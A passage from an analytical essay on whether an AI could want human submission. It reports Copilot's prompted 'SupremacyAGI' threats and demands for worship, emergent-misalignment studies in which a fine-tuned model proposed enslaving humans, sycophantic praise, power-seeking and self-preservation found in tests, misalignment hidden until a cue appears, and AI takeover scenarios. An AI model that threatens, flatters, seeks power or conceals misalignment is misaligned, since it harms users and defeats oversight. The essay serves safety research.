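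We can learn much less from the human cases about what an AI would do once it was secure. Xi and Kim may enjoy praise, so their demands could continue for a reason an AI might not share. They also still depend on soldiers and officials who could overthrow them. Surveillance has not made either man as secure as the AI in the example was after it built its robots, when people could do it only a tenth of the harm they once could.

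## Could an AI want submission for its own sake?

Evolution shaped the brains of people who enjoy deference, and most of them grew up seeing winners get applause. An AI has no such history, but it might still come to want submission if its designers copied human social drives into it, or if it learned to want it by imitating human writing, which includes many tyrants and gods who demand submission.

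### An AI with human social drives

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, expects that someone may eventually build an AI that learns roughly as a brain does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) treats such an AI as a reinforcement learner. It tries things, code called the reward function scores the results, and it comes to want whatever scores well. He thinks humans have a reward function too, which makes eating pleasant when we are hungry. An AI's programmers could write this code however they liked, and Byrnes considers it their most important chance to make the AI safe.

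Byrnes expects an AI without any social rewards to be a "ruthless sociopath", so he looks for human drives worth copying. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend feels good. An AI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them. Approval Reward works the same way but applies when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want to be liked, get credit for helping, and follow social norms and take pride in doing so. Byrnes hopes this pride would restrain an AI that would otherwise try to maximise bliss.

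In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that people have a "drive to feel feared", or "drive to receive submission", separate from Approval Reward, which does not make people want to be feared. This drive leads people to pursue dominance, as the drive to feel liked or admired leads them to pursue prestige. Byrnes suggests that a circuit deep in the brain detects another person's fear or submission and makes it rewarding, especially when eye contact shows that the other person is thinking about you. He offers this as a sketch that may be wrong.

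If the two drives are separate, programmers could include one and leave out the other. Byrnes sees no use for the drive to feel feared in making an AI safe. He would also leave out two hostile drives, one that makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering and one that makes them pick fights. In his theory, these are the friendly drives with the sign reversed, so programmers could remove them by making the AI regard everybody as a friend. It could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. His main doubt is that the AI might have to simulate an emotion to recognise it in people. If so, it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

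### Making people adore it

An AI that only wanted admiration could still be dangerous. Byrnes presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that a superintelligence that wanted people to admire it "would brainwash humans into adoring fans" and then alter their brains so that they could feel more adoration than any human can now. Such an AI would not need the portraits or compulsory rallies of a personality cult.

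The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride in one's own virtues. Some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, without trying to control what that figure thinks. Someone who is proud of being honest may refuse to tell a lie even if nobody could ever detect it. Making everyone believe she was honest would not help her, because she wants to actually be honest.

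The pessimist doubts that such pride lasts without other people who can catch you out, and points to what unchecked power does to people. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held a lot of power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly humble. But his power was not absolute, so he is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave. Byrnes concludes that this pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires it in the right way.

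The obvious way is to reward the AI when a person it looks up to, whom Byrnes calls Hugh, approves of what it does. As an invented example, suppose Hugh approves of 100 answers, 90 honest and 10 flattering lies. An AI that learned to please Hugh would earn approval for all 100, while one that learned to be honest would earn it for only 90. Byrnes thinks this would probably produce an AI that craves status in the ordinary way and is happy to lie and cheat for approval. He would rather start with an AI that hates being confused and loves understanding things. It might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and then take pride in being like them. He admits he doesn't fully understand how this happens even in humans.

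Byrnes also thinks admiration is rewarding in proportion to how much seems to be at stake in dealing with the admirer. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. Hegel similarly argued that a master gets little from a bondsman's recognition. If programmers copied this feature, an AI that had wanted human admiration for its own sake might lose interest once humans could no longer affect the AI. But Byrnes thinks programmers could choose whose approval the AI cares about, and they might fix that choice permanently.

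### Is the taste for status built in?

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, thinks humans may have no drive for status. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, an online essay with a discussion below it, includes a summary of his view. He thinks people basically want "empowerment", or influence over what happens next, and seek status because it brings influence. On this view, a child can learn to seek status without a special brain circuit for it, because she sees that other people can do many things she can't and that they do more for children they look up to.

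Byrnes replied in the same discussion that genes build a status drive into the brain and that learning adds to it. He had explained in *Social status part 2/2* how both could be true. People keep away from cliff edges because they know a fall would hurt them, but they also have an inborn fear of heights. Similarly, someone may want to take the lead because the leader gets to choose the restaurant, or because she enjoys being admired or feared.

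One of his arguments is that people in the same culture differ greatly in how much they care about status. If they had merely learned that it was useful, he would expect most of them to seek it. But status may be easier to get or more useful for some people than others, so this isn't conclusive. Better evidence comes from cases where people seem to enjoy status that gives them no influence. The essay on evolution suggests playing the hero in a computer game as a possible example, since the grateful villagers can't do anything for the player. Cannell could reply that the player enjoys influencing the game's world, or that a habit learned among real people has carried over to imaginary ones.

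If Byrnes is right, a brain-like AI would crave status only if programmers wrote a suitable drive into its reward function. On Cannell's view, an AI that wanted influence would learn to seek status among humans even without such a drive, but should lose interest when it found better ways to get what it wanted. The learned desire may still persist after it stops being useful, as it does in people who saved anxiously when they were poor and can't stop once they are rich.

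### A chatbot that demanded worship

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, first learn by predicting human text. In February 2024, users found that a particular prompt could make Microsoft's chatbot Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI. According to Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI*, the chatbot told one user "I am your superior and your master" and ordered him to praise its greatness. It cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024" and threatened to send drones after people who refused. Another user said she had post-traumatic stress disorder and asked it to stop using emojis. It agreed, then said it had been joking and put one after almost every word. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* reports that Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began investigating.

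The episode shows that a model can produce a convincing demand for submission, and that Microsoft's safeguards did not reliably prevent it. It is very weak evidence that Copilot wanted worship. The users' message supplied the name and the idea that people had to worship it, so Copilot was continuing a story they had begun, and the drones in that story were not real. One person needed several attempts to get this response. The chat also tended to end if users resisted too openly, which would be an unlikely reaction from a ruler who wanted submission.

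### From bad code to enslaving humans

Models have also made similar remarks without being asked to play a tyrant. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples.) Afterwards it wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, one answer was that AI should enslave humans.

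The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment, and according to Nature Asia, they also found it in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. The 20 per cent figure covers all misaligned answers, including violent advice, so the model proposed enslaving humans less often than that.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. A helpful teacher might write flawed code for a class, but an assistant who puts it in a customer's program without saying so is either careless or malicious. The model may have learned to be that sort of character.

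Several later findings support this explanation. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that researchers have found features inside models that correspond to personas and help cause the effect. Even outdated names for birds can shift a model's apparent identity. Researchers have also found that models take on a broadly bad persona more easily than they behave badly in only one area. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in which researchers identified a single direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with misalignment. When they added it to a normal model, up to 50 per cent of responses were misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model ended the problem.

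If narrow training can make a model adopt a whole character, the model could also adopt that character's desire for submission. Villains in fiction often want worship for its own sake, so a model that faithfully imitated one would keep demanding it after winning. But *Re-Emergent Misalignment* explains the effect of narrow training as an erosion of earlier safety training. If so, the model may have lost a restraint without gaining a coherent set of wants. Researchers have not settled which explanation is right.

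Giving models better examples to imitate has not solved the problem so far. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI in models' initial training data. This changed how the models normally behaved, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets. One model recommended "absolute censorship" to limit cultural and political diversity, which would be authoritarian but would not require anyone to submit to an AI.

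The rates are less reliable than they look. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies use about fifty questions or fewer, sometimes fewer than ten, and that the result depends on which model judges the answers and the threshold it applies. Their own benchmark has 3,202 test items and separates eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. A rate of 20 per cent might reflect hostility to humans in one model and dangerous advice in another. The benchmark has no category for demanding praise or deference.

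### Saying it and seeking it

A model that writes that AI should enslave humans may be playing a role, much as an actor can play Richard III without wanting the English crown. It has only answered a question, and it gave up nothing to do so. To show that it was pursuing submission, the model would have to try to make humans submit in different situations, keep trying after the first attempt failed, and give up something else in the process.

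The distinction would matter little to people controlled by a model that acted out the part. Suppose an AI agent that runs a company's payroll slips into a tyrannical persona for a day. It could withhold everyone's wages until they grovelled, and the staff would have to submit even if the persona was gone by the next morning.

Some recent tests examine what models do as well as what they write. *SysAdmin* (2026) looked for power-seeking in leading models, such as attempts to preserve themselves, gain autonomy, acquire resources or hide what they were doing. It confirmed 40 cases across all the models. Power-seeking was easy to detect when the researchers explicitly directed models towards such goals. The kinds of power it looked for would be useful for many purposes, and none requires anyone to show respect.

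*neuralFOMO* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models want status. Eight models each played a game against another model. Each chose one of four ways to divide points between itself and its rival, and could revise that choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the rival had chosen. A model that gave up its own points merely to stop a rival from getting ahead would be valuing rank above points. The study found envious behaviour in some situations and not in others. But a model may try to win because games are usually played to win, and beating a rival is different from making it submit.

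*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested whether labels of high and low status affected how often models gave way to each other. When both models had the same status, the more capable one gave way about 76 per cent of the time. When it had the higher status, it gave way only 37 per cent of the time, while the weaker model's behaviour hardly changed. When the weaker model had the higher status, both gave way about 75 per cent of the time. A high-status label can therefore make a capable model less likely to give way, but the experiment did not test whether any model wanted the label.

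Current models are better known for giving praise than for demanding it. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) compared the praise models gave with what the user's work deserved. On moral reasoning tasks, the praise was excessive 53.9 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An early desire for approval might look like this, because a weak AI can't force anyone to admire it and would have to be agreeable. Byrnes predicts that an AI that wanted immediate human approval would flatter people, whereas one that wanted their eventual approval would try to brainwash them. But we would also expect flattery if training had simply rewarded answers that people liked.

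### Would a human ruler be worse?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human who used AI to seize power would be worse than an AI that seized it. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and everyday life rewards them too when people get away with them. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI during training far more closely than parents can watch a child.

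The comparison has to be between the humans and AIs that would actually take over, and these are unlikely to be typical. Davidson expects such humans to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. If an AI took over, its developers' training must have failed to keep it cooperative. But the training might have failed only to teach the AI not to grab power, and the AI might still have fairly good values in other respects. Davidson also thinks humans are more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful.

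He raises several objections himself. We know much less about the values of future AIs than about human values, so AIs that seize power could be worse than the worst humans. Future training may also consist mostly of automated tasks, which reward an AI for getting things done and not for being kind. An AI trained this way might waste the future on something worthless, but it would have no obvious reason to demand submission from people.

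Another objection is that human rulers may behave better once they are secure, because they no longer need to hurt anyone to stay in power. That would be true of a ruler who used cruelty or praise as a tool. The objection is weaker for Kim Il-sung, who expanded his cult after eliminating his potential rivals, and for Stalin, who ordered a monument to himself at 71.

A reader of Davidson's essay objected that AI learns from human data and so from human vices. Emergent misalignment strengthens this objection because it shows that a little narrow training can bring those vices out. Davidson also writes that developers reward AIs for "appearing nice". This is worrying because, as Byrnes argues, learning to appear honest is easier than learning to be honest.

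Davidson's argument still seems fairly strong about submission. Some humans enjoy making others submit, and such people are probably more common among those who gain power. Nobody has shown that an AI has the same desire. The argument is weaker as a general forecast, because an AI that seized power might be very unlike the polite assistants he starts from.

### The six tests on an AI

Some of the tests for human rulers are easier to use on an AI, because researchers can create the circumstances they need instead of looking for them in history. They can make people's deference hinder the AI's other goals as much as they like and see whether the AI still seeks it. They can also tell the AI truthfully that a person will obey whatever happens, so that a pledge of loyalty would add no information. If the AI still insisted on the pledge, at some loss to its other goals, it would be behaving like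 a ruler who craves submission.

Demanding praise in private is weaker evidence of a craving in an AI than in a human ruler, because chatbots talk to most people one at a time. Copilot demanded worship in conversations that no other user could see, but that privacy only reflects how chatbots work. It is also hard to say who the audience is. A human ruler can't attend every ceremony, but an AI connected to enough cameras would see them all, including those it arranged purely to intimidate the participants. A better test would be whether the AI demanded a bow from someone who lived alone, would never meet another human and had no power to resist.

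Checking whether the AI still demands displays of submission once it is secure remains a useful test, but it could miss a craving modelled on Byrnes's theory, because people's deference might become less rewarding as they became less important to the AI.

Sincerity is a much weaker test of whether an AI wants admiration or only control if the AI can change minds. An AI that wanted admiration could make people truly adore it, but one that wanted only control might do the same, because people who adore a ruler do not plot against him.

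The two AIs might still differ in how far they went. One that wanted control could stop once people were harmless, and it might find it simpler to make them contented or forgetful than devoted. One that wanted admiration would keep increasing people's devotion long after doing so stopped making them less dangerous, as Byrnes's pessimist fears. An AI that enjoyed submission might want people to kneel against their will. It would then have to leave them a will of their own, so it might avoid brainwashing them.

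### What developers could look for now

Developers could do a simple check on a brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes imagines by reading its reward function before switching it on. A term that rewarded the AI when people seemed frightened or submissive would be an obvious warning. The absence of such a term would not be enough to reassure them, since Cannell's account implies that the AI could learn to seek status anyway.

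Language models have no such list of drives, so developers would have to study the models' choices. They could borrow the method that Pikulina and Tergiman used to separate a wish for power from a wish for its results. Suppose a model can finish a task for 10 points, or for 9 after making the user apologise and address it as a superior. If it takes the 9 points, the developers should offer the choice again, replacing the show of deference with a neutral exchange of the same length. If the model now takes the 10 points, it gave up a point earlier for the deference rather than for a longer conversation. The developers should also tell it that the user will remember nothing, so that the deference can't be useful later. The result would mean little unless the model's other choices showed that it cared about points.

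Asking the model what it wants would be easier but less reliable. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks a model's answers by comparing how motivated it says it is with the tasks it chooses and how hard it works on them. The same comparison could show whether a model that said it wanted respect did anything to get it.

Researchers have measured some simpler likes and dislikes. Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, conclude that models behave as if some experiences were good for them and others bad, and that they try to end the bad ones when they can. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a critical review, reports that two of the study's measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models. At that correlation, one measure would account for only about 22 per cent of the variation in the other, though the two agreed more closely in more capable models.

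*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites a finding that 25 models share an internal "pain direction", which responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. This is some evidence that the models are sensitive to disapproval. But many people who hate having their work rejected would be embarrassed if anyone bowed to them, so sensitivity to disapproval doesn't imply a desire for submission.

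The same paper proposes three checks that could be applied to a desire for submission. Different measures of the state should agree, and the state should predict what the model does outside the setting that produced it. If fine-tuning produced the state, the model should also still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation. This last check helps to separate a lasting change in the model from the effect of the conversation. Copilot's demands would probably have failed the second check, since they seem to have depended on a particular message.

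A model could also pass every test and still want submission. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only hid it, so that models did well on standard tests but misbehaved when a particular cue appeared. For a model that wants submission, the most important cue may be power. Developers could test for this by giving a model power over simulated people who cannot resist or reward it, and seeing whether it makes them submit.
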